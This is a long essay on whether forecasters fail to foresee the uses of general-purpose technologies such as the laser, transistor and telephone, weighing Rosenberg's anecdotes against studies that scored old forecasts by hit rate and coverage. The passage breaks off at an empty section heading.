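# Do Forecasters Underimagine the Uses of General-Purpose Technologies?

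## General-purpose technologies and forecasts of their uses

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, so the term can cover a way of organising work or a body of knowledge as well as a machine.

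General-purpose technologies have most of their economic effect outside the industry that makes them. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, an essay that also classes artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology, notes that the largest gains from electrification came through higher productivity in almost every industry that bought the power. To predict what such a technology will lead to, forecasters have to say something about inventions nobody has made yet, in industries they may know little about. Whether they regularly imagine too few of those inventions depends partly on the historical record and partly on what one decides to count.

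### Three properties and a two-way incentive

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. The definition has three parts. The technology is pervasive, meaning that many other industries buy it as an input, and it has inherent room for technical improvement. It also has "innovational complementarities", which means that when it improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive.

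General-purpose technologies are pervasive because each performs a generic function that many products turn out to need. The steam engine and later the electric motor supplied continuous rotary motion, and electronic circuits supply binary logic. Neither function looked universal at the start. Sewing and polishing were done by hand and had no evident connection to a turning shaft, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg ask who would have thought of carburetion, the mixing of fuel and air in a car engine, as a form of computing.

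The third property works in both directions. An industry earns a gross return π(*z*, *T*), where *z* is the quality of the core technology and *T* is the level to which the industry has developed its own products around it. The key assumption is that ∂²π/∂*z*∂*T* > 0, which means that a further increase in *T* earns more when *z* is higher. The industry therefore invents more after the core technology improves. Likewise, when the supplier's customers have better products of their own, they want more of the core technology, and a further improvement in *z* earns the supplier more.

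Rechargeable batteries can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose a vacuum-cleaner company could design a cordless model for $3 million. The model would bring in $2 million with a battery that runs for ten minutes and $5 million with one that runs for forty, so the company goes ahead only if the better battery exists. Makers of drills and lawnmowers face the same costs and revenues. The better battery would cost the battery company $8 million to develop and earn it $3 million from each kind of appliance, so it makes a profit only if all three industries buy it. If the battery company foresees all three uses, it develops the battery and every company profits. If it thinks only of the vacuum cleaner, it stays with the ten-minute battery, and nobody makes a cordless appliance.

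So in the theory, a failure to imagine uses holds back the technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show this in a version of their model where the two sides take turns bringing out a new generation while the other's stands still. They use the discount factor, the weight each side gives to future payoffs, as a stand-in for how well it can foresee the other side's next generation. Better foresight leads both technologies to settle at a higher level. With no foresight, each side behaves as if the other had stopped improving for good. This is a result about a model, and they admit that the discount factor is a shortcut for a proper treatment of uncertainty, but it explains why growth economists should care about what inventors and their customers can foresee.

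The cordless vacuum cleaner is a complementary invention, meaning a later invention that makes an earlier technology useful for something new. Such inventions make forecasting difficult because, as Rosenberg explains in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the impact of one invention often depends on another that may not exist yet. Rosenberg's main example is the laser, which was of no particular use for telephone calls until engineers had optical fibre good enough to carry its light. When the first lasers appeared in the early 1960s, fibre was still primitive. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000. Anyone predicting the laser's future in 1962 would have had to consider progress in glass as well as in lasers.

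### Four things a forecast can be about

Forecasters may predict what a technology will be able to do, what people will use it for, how fast it will spread, or how it will affect society. A "use" here means a purpose people put the technology to, not how well it performs or how many people own it.

Professional forecasters have mostly concentrated on aspects of a technology other than its uses. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Academies, 2010) defines technology forecasting in terms of invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance and rate of diffusion, and does not include uses. A forecaster could predict all of these well and still have little idea what people would do with the technology.

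Thomas Edison's phonograph, a machine for recording and replaying sound, shows how the four come apart. It was too narrow a device to count as a general-purpose technology, but it is convenient because its inventor made forecasts of all four kinds in one magazine article. Edison, in *The Phonograph and Its Future* (1878), was broadly right about what the machine would do: keep sounds, replay them at will, and allow people to copy them without limit. (He was too pleased with the model he had. It was "practically perfected", he thought, as far as faithful reproduction went, whereas *From Talking Machines to Music Machines*, a modern history, describes its recordings as fragile and hard to understand.)

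Edison's list of uses for the phonograph was long and mostly sensible. It included letters, talking books for blind or busy people, music, language teaching, speaking toys and clocks, and recordings of the last words of dying relatives. He considered dictation the phonograph's "main utility" and planned its design accordingly. He ranked entertainment lower, but it became the most lucrative use of early recording, according to the UC Santa Barbara Library.

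Edison predicted the timing badly. The article promised talking dolls for the coming Christmas, but the Edison factory produced them in 1890. The spring-driven disk machine meant for offices got as far as working prototypes, according to Rutgers University, home of the Edison papers, but never became a commercial product. Edison nevertheless declared in *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888) that the predictions of ten years earlier were "now verified", which is one reason to be wary of forecasters' assessments of their own predictions.

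Edison's social forecasts were the strangest. He expected the phonograph to revolutionise telegraphy, and thought that businessmen would choose to stand half a mile apart and negotiate by telephone to get a complete recording, which never became a normal way to do business. In the same passage, however, he described subscriber No. 923 in New York asking for a private three-minute connection to subscriber No. 1001 in Boston. Apart from the recording, this is a fair description of the long-distance telephone service that later arrived.

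One inventor's article can't establish a general pattern, but there is some wider evidence that some things are harder to forecast than others. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technological change itself. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to specific expertise.

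*Generality, Recombination and Re-Use* (Bresnahan 2010) draws a distinction that may help explain why expertise counts for so little, at least in forecasting uses. It separates technical knowledge, what a firm knows about its own production possibilities, from entrepreneurial knowledge, what it knows about other firms and industries. Foreseeing uses takes both, and the inventor of a core technology can have plenty of technical knowledge but hardly any entrepreneurial knowledge.

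### Hit rate and coverage

Suppose forecasters publish ten predictions about the uses of a new technology, and six come true. Their hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true, is 60 per cent. Forty years later, historians agree on twenty uses that mattered, and the six correct forecasts included five of them. The sixth was of a use that stayed trivial. Coverage, the share of the uses that mattered that someone had forecast, is then five out of twenty, or 25 per cent. The other fifteen are unnamed uses, which no forecaster had listed when the predictions were published.

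Hit rate and coverage can move in opposite directions. A cautious forecaster who publishes only the two safest predictions might have a hit rate of 100 per cent but coverage of 10 per cent. Another who lists 200 conceivable uses might identify 18 of the 20 actual uses, which gives coverage of 90 per cent but a hit rate of 9 per cent. Researchers in information retrieval call these measures precision and recall, and rarely rely on either alone.

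Studies of old technology forecasts tend to report only the hit rate. In Wise's study, less than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examines Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, though the figure was about 80 per cent in computers and communication.

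Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker that looked into the record of long-range forecasting, called the list perhaps the "easiest-to-evaluate" part of Kahn and Wiener's book. The total number of predictions in such a list is known, so a reader can calculate the share that came true. There is no matching list of the uses of computers that Kahn and Wiener should have included, so we cannot tell from the 80 per cent figure how many they missed.

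Coverage is harder to measure, and the result can depend heavily on the researcher's choices. The researcher must decide, with hindsight, which uses mattered and how finely to divide them. Shopping by computer, for example, could count as one use or a dozen. Reading more forecasters also tends to raise measured coverage, because each one can only add to the list of named uses.

Coverage also depends on how specific a forecast has to be to count. Bresnahan remarks that almost all important ideas "have been anticipated somewhere", including the idea of using something like a computer for something like business data processing. On Bresnahan's account, no version of that idea before the computer was specific enough for anyone to commit serious money to it. Coverage will look high if vague anticipations count, and much lower if a forecast has to be something an investor could have acted on. Disagreements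 about how well forecasters have done may be more about this threshold than about the facts.

Still, measuring coverage is necessary to tell whether forecasters underimagine uses. Much of a general-purpose technology's effect comes from complementary inventions, so a set of forecasts could be entirely correct and still omit most of the technology's eventual uses. A hit rate would not reveal this gap because it includes only the uses that forecasters named.

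### Forecasts and scenario exercises

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, preferably by a stated date and with a stated probability. A scenario exercise is a set of contrasting stories about the future, usually without probabilities, that people write to test their plans. In practice the two overlap. The National Academies list creating scenarios as one application of technology forecasting, and anyone who writes a story set in 2040 needs some picture of that year's technology.

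Scenario exercises need different scoring. If an exercise consists of four mutually exclusive stories, at least three will not come true, so the hit rate means very little. Coverage still makes sense as a measure of how many of the uses that later mattered appear in at least one story. Contrasting stories do not guarantee broad coverage, because the four might differ sharply over wars, elections and regulation while the people in all of them use the technology for the same few purposes. Most of the later uses of AI are still unknown, so a critic of today's AI scenarios cannot yet work out their coverage, but can check whether they allow for later inventions at all.

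Rosenberg argues that people, inventors included, have shown a "remarkable inability" to foresee the uses of new technologies, largely because those uses depended on later improvements and complementary inventions. The main rival view is that forecasters named many of the important uses in advance, and that their worst mistakes were about timing, which uses would dominate, and the effects on society.

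## The case that forecasters miss the later uses

An inventor who has just built a working machine may still have little idea what people will do with it. Rosenberg, a Stanford economist, made this the main point of his 1996 paper. He thought that once a technology works, people still have to find out what it is for, how far it will improve and what else it needs. He was disputing a view he attributed to Joseph Schumpeter, an earlier economist of innovation, that the first successful product settles the big uncertainties and leaves other firms only to imitate it.

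He thought "ignorance" might be a better word than "uncertainty" for this state of mind. A farmer uncertain about next year's harvest can list the possible yields and give each a rough probability, but people looking at the first laser could not have listed its possible uses. A forecaster who doubts a date can widen the range of years, but that doesn't account for a use nobody has thought of.

### The telephone, the radio and the transistor

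Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", a title Rosenberg calls glaringly misleading. He connects it with an early belief that the telephone was a business instrument like the telegraph, for exchanging specific messages such as the terms of a contract. Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down a chance to buy the patent for $100,000.

This is the weakest of Rosenberg's cases. A patent's title is not a forecast, and one claim in Bell's patent covers a method of "transmitting vocal or other sounds telegraphically", so Bell knew the device could carry speech. Western Union's refusal is better evidence, because the company had money at stake. But Rosenberg also reports that in 1879 the company offered to leave the telephone business if Bell would keep out of telegraphy, so it had evidently started selling telephone service within three years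 of refusing the patent.

Radio is a stronger case. Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to buy radio sets to send private messages between points that no wire could connect. He was right about the ships, but he did not think of broadcasting the same programme to anyone who cared to listen, which became the main market. Even a man who later led the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because they were the only occasion when one person regularly addressed a mass public.

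The transistor, which amplifies electrical signals, came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. According to Rosenberg, the *New York Times* buried the news in a radio column and suggested that the device might improve hearing aids, "but nothing more". He dates the announcement to December 1947, but that was when the first transistor worked, and Bell Labs didn't tell the public until 30 June 1948 (Linda Hall Library, *The Transistor*, 2022). The newspaper item did run on page 46, but its opening sentence, which the IT History Society quotes, mentioned "several applications in radio" where engineers ordinarily used a vacuum tube, the bulky glass amplifier of the day. Rosenberg later softened his claim, writing in BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations* that the newspaper mentioned hardly any uses beyond hearing aids.

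The hearing-aid forecast also came true. The first consumer product with transistors was a hearing aid, the Sonotone 1010 of 1952.

Better-informed journalists listed more uses for the transistor. *Little Brain Cell*, an unsigned report in *Time*, guessed that it would first amplify currents in telephone circuits. *The Transistor*, which the trade magazine *Electronics* had published by September 1948, described the device as ideal for hearing aids and "personalized radios", and also listed large computers as a use. Unlike vacuum tubes, transistors have no heater, so engineers could pack many of them into a small space without overheating them. Pocket radios arrived in 1954, and Americans bought more than 100,000 of the first model, the Regency TR-1, according to Linda Hall Library.

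Specialists named two of the transistor's most important early uses within months, so the newspaper's silence is poor evidence that nobody could foresee them. Reporters also got little help from Bell Labs, which, according to PBS, held a long, technical press conference and said little about future applications beyond replacing vacuum tubes. But engineers were already building hearing aids, radios and computers with tubes. The *Electronics* writers saw the transistor as a better part for existing machines. They did not describe the integrated circuit, which put many transistors on one piece of material and eventually led to the microprocessor, a computer processor on a single chip. Rosenberg's argument fits these later uses better than the first ones.

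### From the laser to the transatlantic cable

Physicists Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow worked out the theory of the laser in 1958. Townes later recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the idea, because "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications". Rosenberg uses the story to show that even experts at a telephone company could overlook what became perhaps the laser's most important use.

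The refusal was brief. *Being Coherent*, a history of the laser's first three decades, notes that the two men received their patent two years later. Patent Yogi, a patent blog, reproduces the filing data, which list the title as "Masers and maser communications system" (the maser was the laser's microwave predecessor) and the filing date as 30 July 1958. The patent office granted the patent in March 1960, so Bell Labs had a patent on communication by laser two months before anyone had made a laser work.

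Theodore Maiman built the first laser at Hughes Research Laboratories in California. *Laser Evolution* (Hecht, 2009) lists the five areas of use Maiman named when he presented it to the press on 7 July 1960: amplifying light, probing matter, communicating in space, adding communications channels, and concentrating light for chemistry, industry and medicine. The reasoning about channels was sound, because laser light is coherent (its waves keep in step), so engineers can make it carry a signal as they do with radio waves. Its frequency is also far higher than radio's, so it has room for many more signals at once.

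Nobody had a good way to get laser light from one telephone exchange to another. Months after Maiman's announcement, Bell Labs scientists fired laser pulses between two towers 25 miles apart. Colleagues at the far end detected the flashes, but sending signals through open air was unreliable. Bell Labs then tried hollow pipes with heaters at regular intervals, so that the warmed air would act as a series of lenses and keep the beam centered. This failed too. For about ten years, Bell Labs, one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, knew what it wanted to use the laser for but had not found the right complementary invention.

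Optical fibre already existed in a poor form. Rosenberg notes that its first significant use, in the early 1960s, was in medicine, where doctors used it to look inside the digestive tract. Light had only a short way to travel there, but the glass of the time lost too much of it for telephone calls. Two advances in 1970 changed this. Corning, the American glassmaker, produced the first low-loss fibre, and scientists in Leningrad and at Bell Labs independently made small semiconductor lasers that ran continuously at room temperature. Corning's first fibres were too fragile for telephone cables, and the company needed up to two more years to make them durable. Even after AT&T had begun field trials in the mid-1970s, people outside the field could overlook fibre. Rosenberg mentions an otherwise excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that does not discuss it at all.

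The first transatlantic fibre cable, TAT-8, followed in 1988, with about 290 times the capacity of the best cable of 1966. Rosenberg puts the capacity of the cables of the early 1990s at nearly 1.5 million conversations, about 37 times that of TAT-8. By then engineers were working on another complementary invention, the fibre amplifier. TAT-8 needed a repeater roughly every 65 kilometres to turn the fading light into an electrical signal, amplify it and turn it back into light. Hecht describes how David Payne in Southampton and Emmanuel Desurvire at Bell Labs were developing amplifiers that strengthened the light directly and could handle many wavelengths at once.

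Several people in 1960 correctly predicted that lasers would carry telephone calls, but they could not have said through what material, by what year or on what scale. The episode supports Rosenberg's point about how much an invention depends on its complements more than it supports the idea that nobody foresaw the use.

Rosenberg names eight other kinds of use for the laser: precision measurement, navigation, chemical research, compact discs, surgery, printing, industrial cutting and telecommunications. Maiman's five predicted areas cover chemical research, surgery, cutting and telecommunications. He also predicted better radar, which measures distance, so a generous count gives him five of the eight. Among the uses he missed were the compact disc and the laser printer, which depended on other people's inventions, digital sound recording and the computer respectively. A stricter count would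 be lower, since "medicine" is too broad to identify a use such as reattaching a retina. Hecht adds that nobody anticipated the variety of laser treatments, and that Townes at first expected few medical uses.

### Why the uses are hard to see

Rosenberg gives six overlapping causes, which he does not rank. The simplest is that new inventions work poorly at first. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long, and Rosenberg thinks Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, was not far wrong to expect a tiny market for such a machine. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences rejected the gas turbine as an aircraft engine, estimating that it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one for piston engines. Within a year the British had a turbine running at 0.4 pounds. By Rosenberg's figures, firms spend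 about 80 per cent of their research and development money on improving existing products, so anyone who judges an invention by its first model is judging something that engineers are about to change. The turbine committee knew what an aircraft engine was for, though, so its mistake was about performance rather than use.

The second cause is that complementary inventions do not yet exist. Rosenberg writes that a new invention sends people looking for its complements, but nobody can tell how long the search will take. Cheap electricity led almost at once to an aluminium industry, while the electric motor took much longer to become common. An invention that complements one technology may also compete with another. Optical fibre made the laser far more valuable to telephone companies and, during the 1980s, unexpectedly damaged the prospects of communications satellites.

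People also tend to see a new system as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was unsuitable for a canal. In 1915, J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, likewise expected the wireless telephone to reach places where nobody could string a wire and to feed calls into the wired network.

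Elsewhere Rosenberg says that the laser and electricity were hard to judge because they did not replace anything that already existed. So an older technology misleads forecasters if there is one, and they have no guide if there isn't. Both explanations may be true, but together they cover every case, so we can't use them to predict which inventions people will misjudge.

Many inventors were trying to solve one narrow problem. British engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Bell Labs wanted to improve telephone calls with a device that was smaller than the vacuum tube and used less power, according to *The transistor*, by Nokia, the lab's current owner. Howard Aiken, who built early computers to solve equations, still doubted in 1956 that the same design would suit a department store's billing. Medicine has some of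 the clearest examples. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s they were using them for more than twenty disorders, including high blood pressure and alcoholism.

The fifth cause is that the effects cross into other industries. Rosenberg suggests that computers changed air travel at least as much as the aviation industry's own research did. They replaced much of the wind-tunnel work, helped engineers design wings, and became central to autopilots, seat reservations, pilot training and air traffic control. Airlines also combined computers with weather satellites to choose routes that used high-altitude winds, which probably saved well over $1 billion a year in fuel. To foresee that saving in 1950, a forecaster would have needed to know about computing, airline costs and meteorology, and to guess that there would be weather satellites. Rosenberg does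 not check whether anyone predicted these effects, so his examples show that they were hard to foresee but not that forecasters missed them.

Finally, somebody has to identify a need. Batteries, magnetic tape and earphones were all available before Sony's Akio Morita saw that people might want to hear recorded music while they walked or jogged. The engineers had plenty to redesign, but Rosenberg considers Morita's discovery of the market the Walkman's real breakthrough. He describes the video recorder similarly, though it fits less well. American firms first thought of the recorder as equipment for television stations, but some American developers, like their Japanese rivals, knew that households might be a much larger market. The Japanese firms were more confident that they could make the machine cheap enough, and they kept working on it after the American pioneers had given up.

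### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The video recorder example suggests a distinction that Rosenberg does not draw. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided experts' bad predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, experts have the relevant facts but refuse to accept what they imply. Astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, argued against the prospects of flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. In a failure of imagination, experts reason well from the facts they have but make no allowance for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, ridiculed the idea of atomic power and died the year before chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission.

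Rosenberg's cases divide roughly as follows.

| Case | What the people concerned could have known | Clarke's category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turbine committee, 1940 | Enough to expect a much lighter engine, which the British had within a year | Nerve |
| American video-recorder firms | That households were a possible market | Nerve |
| Western Union and the telephone | That the telephone could carry speech | Nerve |
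| Bell Labs lawyers and the laser | That light could carry signals, but not that glass fibre would become clear enough | Nerve about the patent, imagination about the scale |
| *New York Times* and the transistor | The uses in radios and computers, but not the integrated circuit | Nerve about the first uses, imagination about the later ones |
| Marconi and broadcasting | The physics of radio, but not the market | Imagination, in a looser sense than Clarke's |
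| Title of Bell's patent | Not applicable, since a title predicts nothing | Neither |

Marconi is the difficult case, because at the beginning he did lack a vital fact. His first sets sent Morse code, and broadcasting had to wait until radio could carry speech and music. But engineers were testing the wireless telephone over long distances by 1915, and Carty still saw it as an extension of the wires. The technical facts were available by then, but not the idea that a station might profitably send programmes to people who had not asked for any particular message and could not reply. Clarke was thinking mostly of undiscovered science, while in several of Rosenberg's best examples forecasters failed to foresee who the customers would be.

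### Chosen cases, and whose failure they show

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is "anecdotal", but says in its defense that he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. Luc Soete, an economist who discussed the paper at the conference where Rosenberg gave it, objected that historians may be most interested in the technologies whose effects surprised people. He wanted to see a full list of major technologies from the past two centuries before drawing a general conclusion. Suppose there were a hundred, and people at the time had foreseen the main uses of eighty. A historian interested in surprises could still fill a paper with examples from the other twenty. Rosenberg's cases show that people sometimes fail to foresee the main uses of even very important inventions, but they can't show how often this happens.

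Rosenberg's choice of successful inventions matters less than it may seem, because coverage counts only the uses that mattered, and a failed invention has none. The choice does matter to anyone who wants to act on the argument. Most attempts at innovation fail, as Rosenberg says at the outset, and an investor who assumed that every new device had large uses nobody had yet named would have been right about the transistor and wrong about most of the others. Concorde flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Rosenberg therefore advises governments to spread research money over many possibilities and avoid committing early to any one large project.

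Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and the other discussant, agreed that prediction is very difficult but argued that people in the 1950s had imagined a great deal, most of it wrong. They expected routine space travel, and many feared a central government with total technological control, whereas people in 1996 were preoccupied with decentralised information and communication. On this view, forecasters make wrong predictions as well as missing later uses, and encouraging them to be more imaginative might only produce more mistakes. However, Mokyr's evidence is as anecdotal as Rosenberg's, and he too picked his examples with hindsight.

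The most serious difficulty for Rosenberg comes from his own account of radio. David Sarnoff, who led the radio firm RCA, had what Rosenberg calls a lively vision of sending news and music into every household. If a use counts as foreseen once anybody has described it, then broadcasting was foreseen. So the widespread "failure of societal imagination" that Rosenberg describes can't mean that nobody had the idea. He also doesn't date Sarnoff's vision, which matters because describing broadcasting took much less foresight once amateurs had begun to play music over the air.

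In several of his other cases, too, someone close to the invention had the right idea early, and someone with more money, authority or readers did not share it. Townes and Schawlow saw a use in communications that Bell's lawyers did not. The *Electronics* writers named computers as a use, which the *New York Times* apparently had not. Some American engineers saw a home market for the video recorder that their employers failed to reach.

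If forecasts are meant to guide decisions, the people deciding have to know about them and believe them. A battery company that has to foresee its customers' products gets no help from an unknown engineer who has imagined all of them. Rosenberg is convincing about failures of this kind, in which the people who had to decide did not see the use or did not believe in it. Even a diligent reader of forecasts in 1915 would have had trouble telling Sarnoff from enthusiasts whose ideas came to nothing.

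The early history of the laser, the radio and the transistor offers little support for the stronger claim that important uses occurred to nobody. Better candidates for such uses are those that depended on two or three further inventions, such as the compact disc for the laser or the microprocessor for the transistor. In his later essay, Rosenberg added the internet, which he thought nobody had anticipated.

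## The case that forecasters foresee many uses and err elsewhere

Rosenberg was probably wrong that nobody had anticipated the internet. In 1968 J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs predicted that people would send pictures and text, and operate distant computers, on a scale approaching "the universality of telephony". The historian Jill Lepore found this prediction in a collection of forecasts from that year. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) reports her conclusion that most of the machines people expected had since appeared, but that most of them had consequences "wildly different" from the expected ones. Pierce himself wrote, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

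The main rival to Rosenberg's view is close to Lepore's conclusion. It holds that forecasters name many of the important uses early and mostly go wrong about other things. They misjudge dates, social effects, the form a product will take and how many people will want it, and they predict plenty of uses that never come. No single author has argued this at the length Rosenberg argued his view, and most of the support comes from researchers who collected old forecasts and counted how many came true.

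### Why the failures are famous

William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down Bell's telephone patents. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* calls him the man who made the worst decision in American business history, and acknowledges the story's appeal, saying that few things amuse us more than our ancestors' failure to foresee the future. *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 Christian Science Monitor review of a book about bad predictions, also found such predictions "amusing reading".

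People retell wrong forecasts because they are funny, and they seldom retell correct ones. Hardly anyone mentions the *Electronics* writers who suggested in 1948 that transistors would suit hearing aids, portable radios and computers. Someone who knows the record only from anecdotes will therefore think it worse than it is. Soete made much the same objection to Rosenberg, though he thought historians chose their examples because they were surprising, not because they were funny.

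The bias runs the other way when forecasters choose the examples. Peter Diamandis, who founded an organisation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, counted 115 of 147 Kurzweil predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", a success rate of 86 per cent. Dan Luu, an engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, went through the list that Diamandis cited and found that 4 of the 59 predictions clear enough to rate, or 7 per cent, had come true.

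### Counting old forecasts

Wise's 1976 study of American predictions from 1890 to 1940, the oldest of the counted collections, found that less than half came true. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of a textbook on technology management, reports that Wise kept only forecasts he could judge right or wrong and sorted them into 18 areas of technology. The share that was right ranged from 18 per cent of 22 forecasts in housing to 78 per cent of 18 in new materials. The median area had 45 per cent right, and half of the areas fell between 38 and 51 per cent.

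The textbook describes this as "much better than chance", but it is hard to say what chance would be. A guess about a coin toss is right half the time because there are only two outcomes, whereas somebody in 1900 could have predicted any number of things about houses, most of which would have been wrong.

Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. If his forecasters had mainly been too cautious, their predictions of change should have been more accurate. The forecasters seem to have expected too much change about as often as too little, at least in the matters they thought to mention. Wise's finding that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself agrees with Lepore's impression of the 1968 collection.

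Albright's study of the 1967 list by Kahn and Wiener allows a more direct comparison with Rosenberg. The list of a hundred innovations appeared in a book that Wiener and Kahn, a nuclear strategist, assembled from the work of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded. Muehlhauser (2016) explains Albright's scoring in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight experts from a range of scientific fields independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had materialised, a 2 a good one that had materialised, a 3 "Not Yet", a 4 "Oops", and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, as it was for about 45 per cent of them.

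Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields, including defense, health, materials and transport. Computers and communication scored about 80 per cent, and no other field scored above 50. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends for thirty years and be roughly right.

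Kahn and Wiener's entries on the laser are a good reply to Rosenberg's favourite example. The first item on their list covered the use of lasers and masers for sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and weapons. Item 71 was cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, locally and around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Albright's judges put both items among the four best on the list. Kahn and Wiener had paired the laser with the light pipe, the complement it needed, before light pipes worked well; Corning did not produce its first low-loss fibre until three years later. They did not have to know which kind of light pipe would work, since the term covered both glass fibres and the hollow tubes that Bell Labs had tried.

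The reply is only partial. The first item covers measurement, cutting and telecommunications, three of the eight kinds of laser use that Rosenberg names. On a generous reading, Maiman had already named all three in 1960. The item was written after seven more years of work on lasers, but it includes neither the compact disc nor the laser printer. The judges also gave the item's eight applications a single rating, so one success on Albright's scale can contain several correct forecasts and a wrong one. Sending power by laser, for example, has remained marginal.

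Kahn and Wiener's four worst-rated forecasts include human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power generation. Hibernation never became possible. Nuclear explosives can move earth, but mining companies did not adopt them, so that forecast failed as a prediction of use. Rosenberg's paper has few examples of an existing technology for which people imagined a use that never came.

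Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser rejects the kinder reading, that they only meant most of the items had a good chance, because of a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would have taken even-money bets on these, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought the hundred on the first list were more than 83 per cent likely.

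Muehlhauser also qualifies the 45 per cent figure. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items, so we cannot tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. The judges disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit. I would add a caution about using the 80 per cent figure as evidence on uses, because another of the four best-rated items, "pervasive business use of computers", predicts how far computers would spread but not what businesses would do with them.

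### The right use at the wrong time

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor in New York, collected predictions of fast-growing markets for new products, often with dates and dollar figures attached, for *Megamistakes* (1989), the book that the *Monitor* reviewed. According to the review, about 20 per cent proved accurate. An earlier article by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. These figures are much lower than Wise's or Albright's, but market forecasts are harder because they have to get the use, the date and the number of buyers all right.

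Schnaars's best example is AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, which visitors admired at the New York World's Fair in 1964. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a set of long extracts from his book, includes a prediction that 100,000 would be in use by 1975. The Institute for the Future, in a 1969 study for AT&T, expected three million by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion. Forecasters thought that salesmen would visit customers without leaving their desks, that office workers would attach a keyboard to use distant computers, and that people would check share prices, airline reservations and the goods in local shops. Hardly anybody bought the service. Schnaars concluded that this was partly because of high prices, but also because people did not much want to see each other on the telephone.

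People now do nearly everything on that list, though on laptops and smartphones. *Megamistakes* went to press before the World Wide Web existed, and *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply*, an essay written about 25 years later, argues that many of the forecasts Schnaars marked as failures were wrong mainly about timing. The fax machine was an early example. In 1968, when businesses were using about 4,000 machines for correspondence, one executive expected sales to reach 500,000 within a few years. Sales were still only about 300,000 in 1987, after prices had fallen and the machines had become faster. Even the *Monitor*'s list of absurd predictions includes robots that mow lawns, which are now an ordinary product.

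How much a timing error matters depends on who uses the forecast. A company that relied on a forecast of picture telephones and built a factory for them in 1970 would have gone bankrupt before the customers arrived, but someone trying to imagine life in 2020 could have learned a good deal from the same forecast.

The Picturephone also shows that the two views are closer than they first appear. The essay on *Megamistakes* points out that video calls eventually arrived as small additions to cheap general-purpose computing, which many industries had paid to improve. AT&T's forecasters foresaw the use but expected the telephone company to supply it on special equipment. One could call this a timing error or, following Rosenberg, a failure to foresee the complementary inventions. Both descriptions are accurate, and a researcher who checked only whether the forecasters had predicted the use would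 record a success.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Schnaars's examples, which might suggest that forecasters are always too early, may differ because he studied growth markets, where companies and journalists had reasons to be enthusiastic. Of nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the method and the length of time ahead made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best for predicting when something would happen. Experts' forecasts named the most events that eventually happened. If that also holds for uses, asking experts is a reasonable way to collect possible uses, though a poor way to predict when they will arrive.

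Forecasters can use a trend to predict a price correctly and still be wrong about how people will use the technology. Luu describes how Patrick Dixon, a business futurist, correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper but wrongly concluded that households would have many of them by 2005. Albright recommends looking for sustained trends, and his results for computing support him, but predicting what people will do with a cheaper component is a separate problem.

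### Errors of form and demand

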